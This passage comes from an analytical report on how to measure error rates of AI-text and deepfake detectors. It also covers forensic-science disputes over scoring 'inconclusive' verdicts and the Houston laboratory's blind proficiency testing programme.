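With zero false flags in 495 passages, the upper 95% bound on the false positive rate is 0.6% if the passages are independent trials. Epoch AI acknowledges that five passages by one author are not fully independent. If a detector that misjudges an author's style misjudges all five passages, the test has only 99 independent trials and the bound rises to 3%. The right figure is presumably somewhere in between. For a single genre the two bounds are 1.8% and 8.7%, so a university that wants a detector for its science students learns rather little from this test alone. The scientists in the test were also established authors rather than second-year students writing in a foreign language.

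Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 passages, and 16 of them were fiction, about one in ten of the fiction passages. Each author supplied five passages, so at least four of the 33 fiction writers had work wrongly flagged.

Nakajima and Mizuno provide better evidence on scientific prose. They ran 5,000 of the old PNAS abstracts through Pangram, which labelled one as AI-generated, a rate of 0.02% with an upper limit of 0.11%. The abstracts come from 5,000 different papers, so repeated authors matter much less. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened its 2026 position papers with Pangram and rejected 178 of them, or 18.4%, without review. If the rate for old abstracts carried over to those roughly 970 submissions, even the upper limit would imply only about one false flag. But the rate may not carry over, because researchers in 2026 have read a great deal of machine-written prose and many have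 had software correct their English. Nobody has a large certified sample of what these researchers write unaided, so the rate for their writing can't be checked in the same way.

The next table shows the share of AI text that each detector missed with its threshold set to meet the false-positive cap that Jabarian and Imas propose, and the range across the four language models.

| Cap on false positives | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero |
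|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1% to 0.4% | 0.8% to 23% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.1% to 0.3% | 0.4% to 14% | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| 5% | 0% to 0.1% | 0% to 0.8% | 0.2% to 2.9% |

The jump in GPTZero's miss rate from under 3% to 100% depends on a handful of human passages. About 14 of the 1,992 are tied with AI passages at the top of the scoring scale, and a 0.5% cap on false flags allows only nine. No threshold can separate tied passages, so GPTZero meets the cap only when the threshold is so high that it flags nothing. But the 95% interval around 14 in 1,992 runs from about 0.4% to 1.2%, so GPTZero's true false-flag rate could be below the cap. Jabarian and Imas also tried a cap of 0.01%, which 1,992 passages are too few to check, because a single false flag is already 0.05%.

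The cap also has to suit the length of the texts. On restaurant reviews of under 50 words, Pangram's false positive rate was 2.5%, five times the stringent cap.

### Machine text that gets through

In Epoch AI's test, all three detectors caught nearly everything that a model wrote from a plain prompt. They did worse when the model imitated an author, and much worse when it imitated scientific writing. Each detector missed about a quarter of the scientific imitations. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 that Gemini wrote. With so few passages, the true miss rate could be from a third to two thirds, but even a third would matter to a journal. Imitation like this takes no skill, since a student could paste in five old essays and ask for a sixth. Epoch AI did not test paraphrasing tools or editing by hand.

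Jabarian and Imas tested the 2025 versions of the detectors on machine text rewritten by StealthGPT, a paraphrasing tool designed to evade detection. GPTZero missed between 26% and 77% of the rewritten passages, depending on genre and model, while Pangram missed at most 5%.

A detector can also fail when nobody is trying to evade it, because language models change. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 model versions, released by OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite the same 4,000 abstracts. Each model reduced an abstract to its key points, then wrote a new abstract from them. The researchers trained detectors on different selections of these rewrites, always setting the threshold at 1% false positives.

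Detectors trained on the version under test caught a median of 99.9% of that version's rewrites. In practice, a new model's text starts arriving before anyone has trained a detector on it, so Nakajima and Mizuno also trained detectors on only the same company's earlier versions. These detectors caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 versions that had a predecessor. The exceptions were GPT-5, at 26.6%, and Muse-Glimmer, a 2026 Meta model, at 3.8%. Detection rates fell sharply at these two releases rather than gradually as the training data aged.

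The collapses coincided with changes in vocabulary. Nakajima and Mizuno compared how often each version used each word and found that GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most from their nearest predecessors. Detectors trained on OpenAI's three newest versions also did poorly on an older one, catching at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites, so updating a detector for new models may make it miss text from old ones.

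Training on every version did not fully solve the problem. Nakajima and Mizuno first ran 23 specialised detectors and flagged an abstract if any of them did. This caught 98.6% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, because each detector added some false flags. If the detectors' errors had been independent, they would have flagged 21% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on rewrites from all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

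Pangram's results resembled the single detector's, with even fewer false flags and more misses. It labelled 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites as fully human and 80% of Muse-Glimmer's. Its miss rate also varied by discipline, from 27% in the social sciences to 45% in the health sciences. Nakajima and Mizuno counted a miss only when the verdict was "fully human-written", which is the most generous way to score the product. They also left the models' own typography in the rewrites they sent to Pangram, which gave it an extra clue.

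This was Pangram 3.3.2, the version Epoch AI tested. It missed none of the plainly prompted passages, 10% of the imitations, and between 6.5% and 80% of the rewritten abstracts. The abstracts were shorter and some of the models were different, but much of the gap probably comes from the task. A rewritten abstract keeps a human's findings and argument, and some editors would not mind it. A single sensitivity for Pangram would have to average over tasks, and no one knows how common each task is among the texts a journal receives.

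### Images and video from circulation

Several groups have compared how image and video detectors score on laboratory benchmarks and on files that people shared. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors of deepfakes, which are images, recordings or videos generated or altered with AI, on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated in 2024. The AUC of the leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. An AUC close to 1 that falls by half ends up near 0.5, which is equivalent to guessing. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

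Newer detectors have since done better on the same files. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, report AUCs of 0.915 on the images and 0.822 on the videos for a detector that their own company, BitMind, sells. They also report that, with the threshold set at 1% false positives, the detector caught only 24% of the fake videos. A platform that screens millions of mostly genuine videos would need a threshold at least that strict.

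Detectors do worse on content in circulation than in the laboratory partly because of what laboratory benchmarks measure. In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) took general-purpose models that had never trained on forgeries, froze them, and fitted only a linear classifier on top. On a benchmark of videos from 31 generators, this approach reached an AUC of 0.885, against 0.898 for the best specialised detector. Pagon and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks largely measure a general grasp of video rather than forensic skill. General-purpose models may instead represent the traces of forgery well, but the result still suggests that a high score on these benchmarks is weak evidence of specialised skill.

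*AuViRe* (Koutlis and Papadopoulos, 2025) reports in unusual detail how much worse one detector performed outside the laboratory. The detector predicts a speaker's lip movements from the soundtrack and looks for stretches of video where the prediction fails. Its AUC was 0.999 on a laboratory benchmark and 0.755 on 371 social media videos that professional fact-checkers had helped to select. These two figures are not quite comparable, because the longer web videos needed a different way of combining scores. With that method, the AUC on 1,000 laboratory videos was only 0.845, so the like-for-like fall was 0.09. Another method gave 0.962 in the laboratory and 0.710 on the web videos, a fall of 0.25.

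Most of the errors were false positives. A threshold that missed only 8 of the 146 manipulated videos would have flagged 141 of the 225 real ones. Long shots appeared in 43% of the real videos with the highest scores, compared with 4% of those with the lowest. Multiple speakers and languages other than English were also more common in the high-scoring group. These features are unrelated to forgery but were rare in the program's training data.

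*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on political fakes from social media. The best academic detector had an AUC of 0.75 on images and 0.74 on videos. Four of the nine commercial image tools had AUCs above 0.94, but the best commercial video tool reached only 0.78. Several companies advertised accuracy above 98%, but four of the tested tools were below 65%.

Lin and colleagues' set contains very few real images, which makes its false positive rates almost useless. They count 214 fake images and 18 real ones, and even a tool that flagged none of the 18 would have an upper bound of 15% on its false positive rate. The accuracy they give for a model that called everything fake implies 32 real images, which would lower the bound to 9%. They also counted memes, cartoons and Photoshop edits as fake. A tool that looks for traces of AI generators may not flag a Photoshopped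 picture, and its maker would call that correct.

*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 detectors on 79 fakes and 21 real images, chosen to be difficult. Some, for example, were real photographs in which a phone's AI editor had changed one small area. The best detector, Neural Defend's, caught 99% of the fakes and flagged 3 of the 21 real images. Two other commercial products, TruthScan and Hive, flagged no real images but caught only 35% and 30% of the fakes. Both had AUCs of at least 0.90, so their default thresholds were evidently too high for these images. Deshmukh and colleagues call the set a stress test and do not offer it as an estimate of accuracy in the field, which seems right given how they chose the images.

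The drop in accuracy can be small. *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 1B* (2026), Neural Defend's evaluation of its own product, reports 97.84% accuracy on laboratory images and 95.86% on images that had circulated on Reddit. That drop is much smaller than those of 2024, but accuracy alone doesn't show the balance between false positives and false negatives.

### How circulating items get their labels

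Testers who make the fakes themselves know which samples are fake. When they use files already in circulation, someone has to find each item and decide whether it is real or fake, and every way of doing this favours some items over others.

The simplest way to label an image as real or fake is to trust the person who posted it. WildRF, a benchmark of images from Reddit, X and Facebook, used hashtags as labels. According to *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026), its makers collected fakes under tags such as #midjourney and #dalle and real photographs under tags such as #nofilter. Its fakes therefore come almost entirely from people who disclosed them, which someone trying to pass off a fake as real would not do.

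Chandra and colleagues took some of their items from users of a deepfake detection platform, so someone had already doubted many of them. Lin and colleagues' political items went through more filters. They came from a database whose staff look for suspected fakes on social media, in the news and in fact-checkers' files. By October 2025 the database held 939 images and 502 videos, and the test used 232 of the images and 173 of the videos. The researchers left out items whose authenticity seemed too hard to determine. Ten annotators with no expertise in deepfakes then judged the rest by eye. Experts checked the items that fewer than eight annotators had agreed on or that any annotator had called real, and dropped the few that remained ambiguous.

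These are sensible precautions, since a wrong label does more damage than a missing item. But a fake that is hard to label is probably often hard to detect, and a fake so good that nobody questioned it never enters the database. These omissions can considerably inflate measured sensitivity. Suppose 600 crude fakes and 400 convincing ones are in circulation, and a detector catches 90% of the crude ones and 40% of the convincing ones. Its true sensitivity is 70%. If fact-checkers confirm half of the crude fakes and a tenth of the convincing ones, the benchmark contains 300 crude fakes and 40 convincing ones. The detector catches 286 of these 340, so its measured sensitivity is 84%.

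For real items, the bias may be in the opposite direction. The political database includes authentic pictures that people had claimed were fake, and fact-checkers spend little time on ordinary photographs. The real items in such a set are probably stranger than average, so the measured false positive rate may be higher than the rate in everyday use. This could explain part of Koutlis and Papadopoulos's result, although many of the features that caused their program's errors are common in ordinary videos too.

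The worst case is a benchmark labeled partly from a detector's results. If a newsroom runs suspicious videos through a detector and publishes its findings only when the detector's results match them, that detector and any similar one will appear to miss very little in a later test that uses those findings. This is verification bias again, and a tester who downloads the finished list can't easily detect it.

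### Which results carry over

All these tests measure performance on specific generators, prompts and people at a specific time. To estimate the error rate on next month's submissions, an operator would need to know how closely those submissions resemble the sample.

Miss rates measured in tests usually can't be carried over to real use, because they depend on which models produced the fakes. If half of a journal's rewritten abstracts came from GPT-5 and half from Muse-Glimmer, Pangram's test results imply that it would miss 43% of them. With other proportions the figure could be anywhere between 6.5% and 80%, and authors seldom tell an editor which model they used. False positive rates probably carry over better, because people change how they write more slowly than companies release models. Pangram had low false positive rates in three separate tests by groups with no stated connection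 to the company. This is decent evidence that it rarely flags polished English prose from before 2022, but weaker evidence about other kinds of writers and about anyone writing now.

Detectors also change. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on September 30, 2026, so the results of Epoch AI and of Nakajima and Mizuno describe a version the company has since replaced. Nakajima and Mizuno recommend retesting a detector on text from both old and new models whenever a new language model comes out. They suggest first comparing the new model's vocabulary with that of earlier models, since few institutions have the resources to retest for every release. The comparison needs only a sample of the new model's rewrites, and a large shift would be a reason to retest before relying on the detector's results.

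## How inconclusive and mixed verdicts change an error rate

Some verdicts are neither right nor wrong, so a tester needs a rule for scoring them. Epoch AI scored Pangram's "mixed" verdicts as misses and Nakajima and Mizuno did not, a choice that can noticeably change a detector's miss rate. The problem is larger in forensic science, where fingerprint and firearms examiners may answer "inconclusive" and in some studies do so about half the time. The argument over how to score these answers has gone on since about 2019, and much of it applies to detectors.

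### One set of answers, several error rates

A tester can leave inconclusive answers out of the error rate, count them as errors, or keep them in the total without counting them as errors, which in effect scores them as correct. PCAST wanted juries to hear rates that leave out inconclusives, because the evidence against a defendant usually comes from a conclusive examination. It gave the extreme example of a method that produces 990 inconclusive answers, 10 false positives and no correct answers in 1,000 tests. PCAST argued that reporting a false positive rate of 1% would be misleading, because all 10 conclusive answers were wrong, a rate of 100%.

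The choice also matters in real studies. Each row of this table uses one set of answers about samples from different sources.

| False positive rate when inconclusives are: | Counted as correct | Left out | Counted as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCAST's extreme case | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Fingerprints, FBI study | 0.1% | 0.2% | 21% |
| Handwriting | 3.1% | 3.6% | 18% |
| Cartridge cases | 0.9% | 1.9% | 51% |
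| Bullets, examiners who never ruled out a gun on fine marks | 0.4% | 100% | 100% |

*A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (Luby and Kadane, 2025) gives the fingerprint and bullet figures, and *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* (Kukucka, 2022) gives the handwriting counts. *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues, 2024) gives the two outer figures for cartridge cases, and the middle one is calculated from them. The bullet and cartridge-case data come from one study by the FBI and the Ames Laboratory, in which 173 examiners made 8,640 comparisons. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2023) reported false positive rates of 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases, in effect counting inconclusives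 as correct.

The last row resembles PCAST's extreme case but describes real examiners. Some laboratories let examiners use fine scratches to rule out a gun only if they have a gun to examine. Luby and Kadane put the examiners who never ruled out a gun this way in a separate group. Because of how the group was defined, any conclusive answer its members gave about two bullets from different guns was a mistake.

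Yet their matches were informative. They declared a match for about 85% of bullet pairs from the same gun and 0.4% of pairs from different guns, so a match was roughly 200 times as likely when the gun was the same. A false positive rate of 100% does not reflect this difference. PCAST's example also omits how the method performs on samples that do share a source, and without that nobody can tell whether its matches are informative.

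### The sides of the dispute

*Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024) reviews eight articles on the question. In the earliest, from 2019, the neuroscientist Itiel Dror and the fingerprint examiner Glenn Langenburg worried that examiners could use "inconclusive" to avoid difficult decisions.

A year later Dror and the psychologist Nicholas Scurich proposed scoring these answers as right or wrong. In their view an inconclusive is a judgment that the evidence is insufficient, and it is an error if the print has enough detail to support a decision. A panel of independent experts, or a majority of the study's participants, would decide which comparisons deserved an inconclusive.

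Hal Arkes, a psychologist, and Jonathan Koehler, a law professor, objected in 2021 that an inconclusive verdict is not a claim about where a bullet came from, so it can't be wrong about the source. They recommended signal detection theory, which measures how well an examiner distinguishes two kinds of item separately from how much evidence the examiner requires before committing to an answer.

The statisticians Alan Dorfman and Richard Valliant took a position closer to Dror and Scurich's. Ideally, they wrote, instruments would measure the marks and an algorithm would determine which inconclusives were mistakes. Until that is possible, they want laboratories to test examiners blind and treat every inconclusive as a potential error.

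Heike Hofmann, Alicia Carriquiry and Susan Vanderplas compared the three scorings in the table with a fourth, which treats an inconclusive as an exclusion. They found that examiners trained in different regions give inconclusive verdicts at different rates, and give them more often for samples from different sources than for samples from the same source. They also separated rates that start from the true source, such as the false positive rate, from rates that start from the verdict, such as the share of declared matches that are right, and suggested the second kind for court testimony. Swofford and colleagues replied that the second kind depends on the mix of same-source and different-source samples in the test, just as positive predictive value depends on prevalence.

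Dror and Scurich are right that examiners can avoid being marked wrong by answering "inconclusive", but their remedy measures agreement with other examiners, not accuracy. Arkes and Koehler avoid that mistake. But if inconclusives count neither for nor against an examiner, one who calls every case inconclusive will have no recorded errors.

The sides are partly answering different questions. A juror who hears of a match wants to know how often examiners declare one by mistake. The left-hand column of the table, together with the matching rate for samples that do share a source, is about right for this. An innocent gun owner wants to know how often examiners will rule the gun out, and in the cartridge-case study they did so in only 49% of the comparisons where they should have. For that person an inconclusive verdict is a failure, however statisticians classify it. In *Validity of forensic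 cartridge-case comparisons*, Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) found that inconclusive verdicts were frequent and raised the probability that the cartridge cases came from different guns. They want prosecutors to disclose these verdicts to the defence.

Examiners in the handwriting study could say that the same person "probably" wrote two samples, and the researchers did not count a wrong "probably" as an error. Kukucka objected to this and to the treatment of inconclusives. In *Reply to Kukucka*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) answered that examiners use terms like "probably" to convey how strong their opinion is, and that inconclusives count neither as errors in the false positive rate nor as correct answers in the true negative rate. That is fair for readers who look at both rates, but people usually quote only the false positive rate.

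### The firearms studies

Cuellar and colleagues reviewed 28 black-box studies of firearms examiners and found flaws in all of them that they consider grave enough to make the studies invalid. One flaw was the way most of the researchers scored inconclusives. Cuellar and colleagues recommend a procedure from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests. PCAST had recommended discarding unclear results, which the FDA calls inappropriate. The FDA's guidance is to compute the error rates twice, counting every unclear result as positive the first time and as negative the second.

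For the cartridge cases, counting every inconclusive as a match gives a false positive rate of 51.4% and a false negative rate of 1.8%. Counting them all as exclusions gives a false positive rate of 0.9% and a false negative rate of 25.6%. The 51.4% is a worst case, not an estimate of how often examiners are wrong. The procedure is useful because it applies one rule to both same-source and different-source samples, so inconclusives can't count in an examiner's favor on both.

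None of the researchers calculated beforehand how many examiners and guns they needed, or showed that their examiners, guns and ammunition resembled those in real cases. None reported using damaged or corroded guns. In the FBI and Ames study, more than 30% of the data were missing because examiners dropped out or skipped items, and the researchers did not properly account for this.

The published confidence intervals also did not account for differences between guns. Examiners in the FBI and Ames study rated 62% of the same-gun comparisons from one Beretta pistol as hard, and none of those from another pistol of the same model. The study used 37 guns for its cartridge cases, so its results depend a good deal on which guns the researchers chose. The published interval for the false positive rate had an upper limit of 1.57%, but Cuellar and colleagues calculate that a valid interval would have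 an upper limit of at least 18%. A detector test that uses thousands of passages from only four language models has the same problem.

In *Towards cumulative forensic science* (2026), Chin, Growns and colleagues think that one of these flaws need not disqualify a study, since other studies may make up for it. But they agree that the research as a whole has not avoided the flaws. Cuellar told Undark, "We don't know how bad this is" (*Rifling Through the Evidence*, 2026). Carriquiry also told Undark that the error rates are unknown, but she stressed that firearms examination is not junk science and that high-resolution microscopy with suitable statistics gives good results.

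### Is the item hard or the examiner cautious?

All the scorings so far treat every inconclusive alike. Luby and Kadane propose using the pattern of answers to attribute some inconclusives to the items and others to the examiners. For example, eight examiners might judge the same four items and return 25% inconclusives overall. If two examiners answer "inconclusive" every time and the other six never do, the inconclusives reflect the examiners. If all eight find the same item inconclusive and reach a definite answer on the other three, the inconclusives reflect that item, which the researchers chose.

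To measure this, Luby and Kadane compute each examiner's share of inconclusives and take the variance of these shares. They do the same for the items. The fraction that they attribute to the examiners is

r = examiner variance ÷ (examiner variance + item variance).

They then count that fraction of the inconclusives as failures. Examiners often see different items, so they also fit a model borrowed from educational testing. It gives each examiner a tendency to decide, θ, and each item a tendency to get a decision, ζ, and sets

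chance of a conclusive answer = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(θ + ζ))).

They then calculate r from the variances of θ and ζ. In the model, examiners account for 20% of the inconclusives on fingerprints from different people, and the resulting "failure rate" is 4.2%, against a reported false positive rate of 0.1%. For bullets from different guns, among examiners willing to rule out a gun on fine marks, examiners account for 87% of the inconclusives and the failure rate is 51%, against a reported 0.8%. So fingerprint examiners, unlike firearms examiners, mostly agreed on which comparisons were too hard.

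The method measures how much examiners differ, which is not quite the same as how many inconclusives they should have avoided. If all examiners were equally overcautious, the examiner variance would be zero and the formula would attribute none of the inconclusives to them. It would attribute every inconclusive to examiners if all the items were equally hard. Luby and Kadane acknowledge that the method can give counterintuitive results. For the examiners who never ruled out a gun on fine marks, the share of different-gun inconclusives attributed to them is 25% using the raw answers and 99.5% using the model. The method also needs every examiner's answer to every item, which few studies publish. It is most useful for comparing studies.

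### Reporting every verdict

Swofford and colleagues, who work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) but write in their own name, argue against reducing three possible verdicts to two error rates. Both rates are zero for a method that always answers "inconclusive", just as they are for a method that is always right. They recommend that researchers instead publish the share of each verdict among samples from the same source and among samples from different sources.

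Two methods can have the same error rates even though their inconclusive verdicts point in opposite directions. In one example, both methods make 1% false matches and 1% false exclusions. The first returns an inconclusive for 10% of same-source samples and 40% of different-source samples, and the second does the reverse. An inconclusive from the first method is therefore four times as likely when the sources differ, and an inconclusive from the second is four times as likely when they are the same. The direction also varies in practice. According to Luby and Kadane, non-conclusive answers were 2.2 times as likely on same-source fingerprints as on different-source ones, but only a third as likely on same-source bullets.

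The table describes a method's performance, but Swofford and colleagues also ask whether the examiner followed the method, which they call conformance. An inconclusive verdict is neither correct nor incorrect, but it is inappropriate if the method's own criteria called for a decision.

At Nanon Williams's 1995 murder trial in Texas, an examiner testified that there was "no way in the world" that the bullet had come from another man's gun. Later testing showed that it had. The examiner had judged the bullet's calibre without first looking at it under a microscope, so an error rate for microscopic comparison could not have applied to that testimony.

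Williams's lawyers took the case to the Texas Forensic Science Commission, the state's forensic regulator, whose *Final Report on Complaint* (2024) adopted the NIST authors' approach. It recommends that laboratories report one table of their own method's verdicts by true source and another showing how often their examiners agree. It also tells examiners not to cite error rates from black-box studies as a measure of accuracy in a particular case. Reed's *Texas Forensic Science Commission Supports NIST Recommendations*, written for NIST, reports that a working group was helping laboratories put the recommendations into practice and that one practitioner expected the start to be difficult.

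In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners* (2024), a study by NIST and the research organisation Noblis, Hicklin, Parks and colleagues had 49 examiners make 3,156 comparisons, many involving damaged bullets. The more damaged the bullet, the more often examiners answered "inconclusive". The share of inconclusive answers also varied with the model of gun and the ammunition. The researchers advise against quoting an overall rate because it would mostly reflect their choice of bullets.

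The Bullet Black Box Working Group's *Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (2025) recommends that anyone who quotes the results state which denominator they used: all bullets presented, only those the examiner thought fit to compare, or only those that got a definite answer. Examiners who saw the same bullets contradicted each other outright less than 1% of the time, and almost all their disagreements were about whether there was enough evidence to decide. Most of the examiners who made no errors gave more inconclusives and fewer correct answers than average, so ranking examiners by error rate alone would reward caution more than skill.

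### "Mixed" labels

A detector's "mixed" label means that a person wrote part of the text and a machine wrote the rest, so unlike an inconclusive result, it can be true or false. If a student wrote every word, "mixed" is a false accusation, though a milder one than "AI".

The table below gives the full results for two of the detectors in Epoch AI's test on the human passages and the imitations of known authors.

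| Detector and text | "AI" | "Mixed" | "Human" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram, 297 imitations | 267 | 12 | 18 |
| Pangram, 495 human passages | 0 | 0 | 495 |
| GPTZero, 297 imitations | 265 | 6 | 26 |
| GPTZero, 495 human passages | 0 | 0 | 495 |

If "mixed" counts as a detection, Pangram's false negative rate falls from 10.1% to 6.1%, and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%. Pangram missed two fewer passages than GPTZero under Epoch AI's rule, but eight fewer when "mixed" counts as a detection.

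A user should follow the FDA's example and apply one rule to both AI and human text. A school that investigates every "mixed" essay should count the label as a flag on both, and a school that ignores the label should not count it as a flag at all. Epoch AI's rule is stricter than either, since it would have counted "mixed" as an error on both kinds of text. This did not affect the false positive rates, because neither detector called any human passage mixed. A vendor could instead count "mixed" as a success on AI text and as harmless on human text, and report a pair of error rates better than any customer would experience.

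In this test, "mixed" was a good sign of machine writing, but every passage was written entirely by a person or entirely by a model. The test therefore doesn't measure how the label performs on essays that a student drafted and a chatbot polished, which are probably the most common reason for a "mixed" verdict in schools. Measuring that would require adding a third row to the table for texts known to have mixed authorship, and deciding how much machine editing makes a text mixed.

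### Refusals and thresholds

Many detectors sensibly give no verdict on very short texts, because a few dozen words contain little evidence, but this changes the measured error rate. Suppose half the reviews on a website have fewer than 50 words, and a detector wrongly flags 2.5% of the short human ones, as Pangram did in Jabarian and Imas's test, and 0.1% of the longer ones. Its overall false positive rate is 1.3%. If the vendor makes the detector refuse short reviews and leaves them out of the calculation, the rate falls to 0.1%, although the detector is no better at judging any review. The website now has no verdict on half its reviews, and anyone posting fake reviews can avoid a verdict by keeping them short.

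Leaving out undecided items also distorts the calculation of positive predictive value. Suppose the lender with 100,000 applications, of which 500 are synthetic, has a detector that can also answer "unable to decide". It flags 450 of the synthetic applications and can't decide on the other 50. Of the 99,500 genuine ones, it flags 995, can't decide on half, and clears the rest. As before, 31% of the flags are right. But among decided cases only, the sensitivity is 100% and the false positive rate is 2%, and with a prevalence of 0.5% the formula then gives a positive predictive value of 20%. It gives the correct 31% when the denominators of both rates include the undecided applications.

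A detector with only two verdicts can in effect abstain, because a high threshold groups doubtful items with genuine ones. "Human" then means "not clearly AI", and a person who reads it as clearance will trust it too much. When GPTZero met Jabarian and Imas's 0.5% cap on false positives only by flagging nothing, it differed from the method in the NIST paper that never decides only in how it labeled its answers.

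Forensic examiners can also choose which results to call inconclusive, and according to *A call for open science in forensics*, that choice directly affects measured accuracy. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* (2023) recommends that examiners who shift their thresholds to suit the case at least disclose it. Vendors could easily disclose more by publishing the share of genuine items and the share of synthetic items in each band of scores. A buyer could then see how many "human" verdicts were near the threshold and work out the error rates for a different threshold.

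Conformance matters for detectors as well, because although the program follows its own steps exactly, the user still chooses the version, the settings and what to paste in. A teacher who gets a "human" verdict on a whole essay and then submits its ten paragraphs one at a time is no longer using the tested method. If the false positive rate is 1% per paragraph and the errors are independent, an honest student has almost a 10% chance of being flagged at least once.

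## Hiding test cases in routine work

Benchmarks and black-box studies test detectors or examiners outside routine work. Forensic laboratories also test their staff on the job, because accreditation requires regular proficiency tests, in which examiners analyse items whose true answers someone else knows. Most of these tests come from a vendor and are open, meaning the examiner knows they are tests. In a blind test, the item looks like ordinary casework, and the examiner learns it was a test only after finishing the work. *Implementing blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories* (Mejia, Cuellar and Salyards, 2020) reports that 98% of forensic laboratories ran some kind of proficiency test in 2014, but only 10% ran blind ones.

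### Why open tests make examiners look better

Open tests are often easy. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) reports that examiners usually have error rates of 1% or less on the firearms tests from Collaborative Testing Services (CTS), a major vendor. The company's president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make the tests easier, and the kits routinely include a bullet from an obviously different type of gun. CTS says its tests do not establish an error rate for the field, but examiners cite their scores in court.

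In 2023 CTS sent out a harder test. Each examiner received sample bullets from a known gun and four questioned bullets, none of which came from that gun. One was the usual easy exclusion, and the other three came from a single different gun. Of the 840 answers about those three bullets, 161 (19%) were false matches. The examiners' professional association investigated and ruled out a sample mix-up. Some examiners said they had assumed at least one bullet had to match. One thought the laboratory no longer allowed inconclusive answers and chose the nearest definite one.

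Scurich and Albright put more of the blame on the design of the tests. The kits were not equivalent. One laboratory bought two, and only one had bullets with marks clear enough for a definite answer. Whoever is right about the cause, the error rate rose from around 1% to 19% on one unusual set of bullets, so a score on these tests depends as much on the vendor's choice of items as on the examiners.

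People also work differently when they know someone is checking, which psychologists call the Hawthorne effect. In the 1970s two groups of researchers sent both declared and disguised samples to drug-testing laboratories, 24 in one study and 10 in the other. Mejia and colleagues report that in both studies the laboratories missed more drugs in the disguised samples. False positives were also more common in disguised samples in the larger study, but less common in the smaller one. A 2001 comparison of two state laboratories that test blood for lead again found more errors on disguised samples, and the researchers suspected that staff took special care with samples they knew were tests.

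Black-box studies also rely on volunteers, and critics suspect that the better examiners come forward. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, Monson and colleagues replied that the law protecting research subjects makes volunteers unavoidable, and that there is no evidence that they perform better than other examiners. But there is no evidence that they are typical either, and some of the study's own volunteers withdrew when they saw how much work it would add to their caseload. A blind programme inside one laboratory avoids this question for that laboratory because it tests everyone who does the work.

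### How the Houston programme works

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police, began hiding tests in its casework in September 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure in detail.

The laboratory's Quality Division runs the programme. It does no casework and reports directly to senior management. Its staff began by studying real submissions to each section, including the packaging and the wording of requests. For each mock case, they take a suspect's name from a fake-name website and a street address from an online map, and they reserve a real case number in the police records system close to the date of the supposed offence.

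Next they need evidence for the test case. For a drunk-driving case, they buy blood with a known alcohol concentration, remove the vendor's label and put the tubes in a standard police kit. For a fingerprint case, a staff volunteer leaves prints on a card or an object, and the local fingerprint database holds the same person's prints under a false name. Managers in the firearms section produce the fired bullets and cartridge cases themselves, often with guns the police were going to destroy. They mark each item with an ultraviolet pen, which leaves a mark the examiner can't see, so they can later tell which gun fired it.

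Staff then take the package to the police property room, where it gets a barcode like any other evidence. They submit the request for analysis in the name of a real officer who has agreed to this, and tell the officer about it in case an analyst calls with a question. Since 2017 the laboratory's software has been able to hide from everyone outside the Quality Division which cases are tests. In most sections, chance decides which analyst gets the case. Fingerprint managers assign most of their cases by hand so that nobody sees the same false name twice, and drug supervisors avoid giving similar samples to analysts who sit together. The target is for tests to equal 5% of each section's casework.

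Analysts know the programme exists, and those who suspect a test say so and explain why. A correct guess earns a Starbucks gift card, and a wrong one costs a dollar. Their explanations help the Quality Division make better fakes. For example, toxicologists noticed that the handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so the division's staff started filling them in with their non-dominant hand. A fingerprint analyst saw prints on a crowbar in places where nobody would hold one. A firearms examiner guessed correctly because a gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it.

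From September 2015 to the end of 2018, the Quality Division submitted 973 tests. By then, the analysts had completed 901 of them and recognised 51 as tests.

| Section | Tests completed | Tests recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Blood alcohol and drugs (toxicology) | 381 | 13 (3%) |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 (11%) |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 (1%) |
| Developing fingerprints on objects | 34 | 3 (9%) |
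| Firearms | 25 | 3 (12%) |
| DNA | 16 | 0 |
| Phones, audio and video | 14 | 0 |
| Firearms, second opinions | 40 | not applicable |

The second opinions are a separate exercise, in which an examiner knows they are checking a colleague's case but doesn't see the colleague's conclusion. The count of 51 is a minimum, since an analyst may suspect a test and not say so.

### What Houston has found

Hundl and colleagues count all 901 results as satisfactory. For toxicology, no errors in 381 tests gives an upper 95% bound of 0.8% on the error rate. For firearms, the discipline with the most disputed error rate, 25 tests give a bound of 11%, so by 2018 the programme had provided little evidence about that rate.

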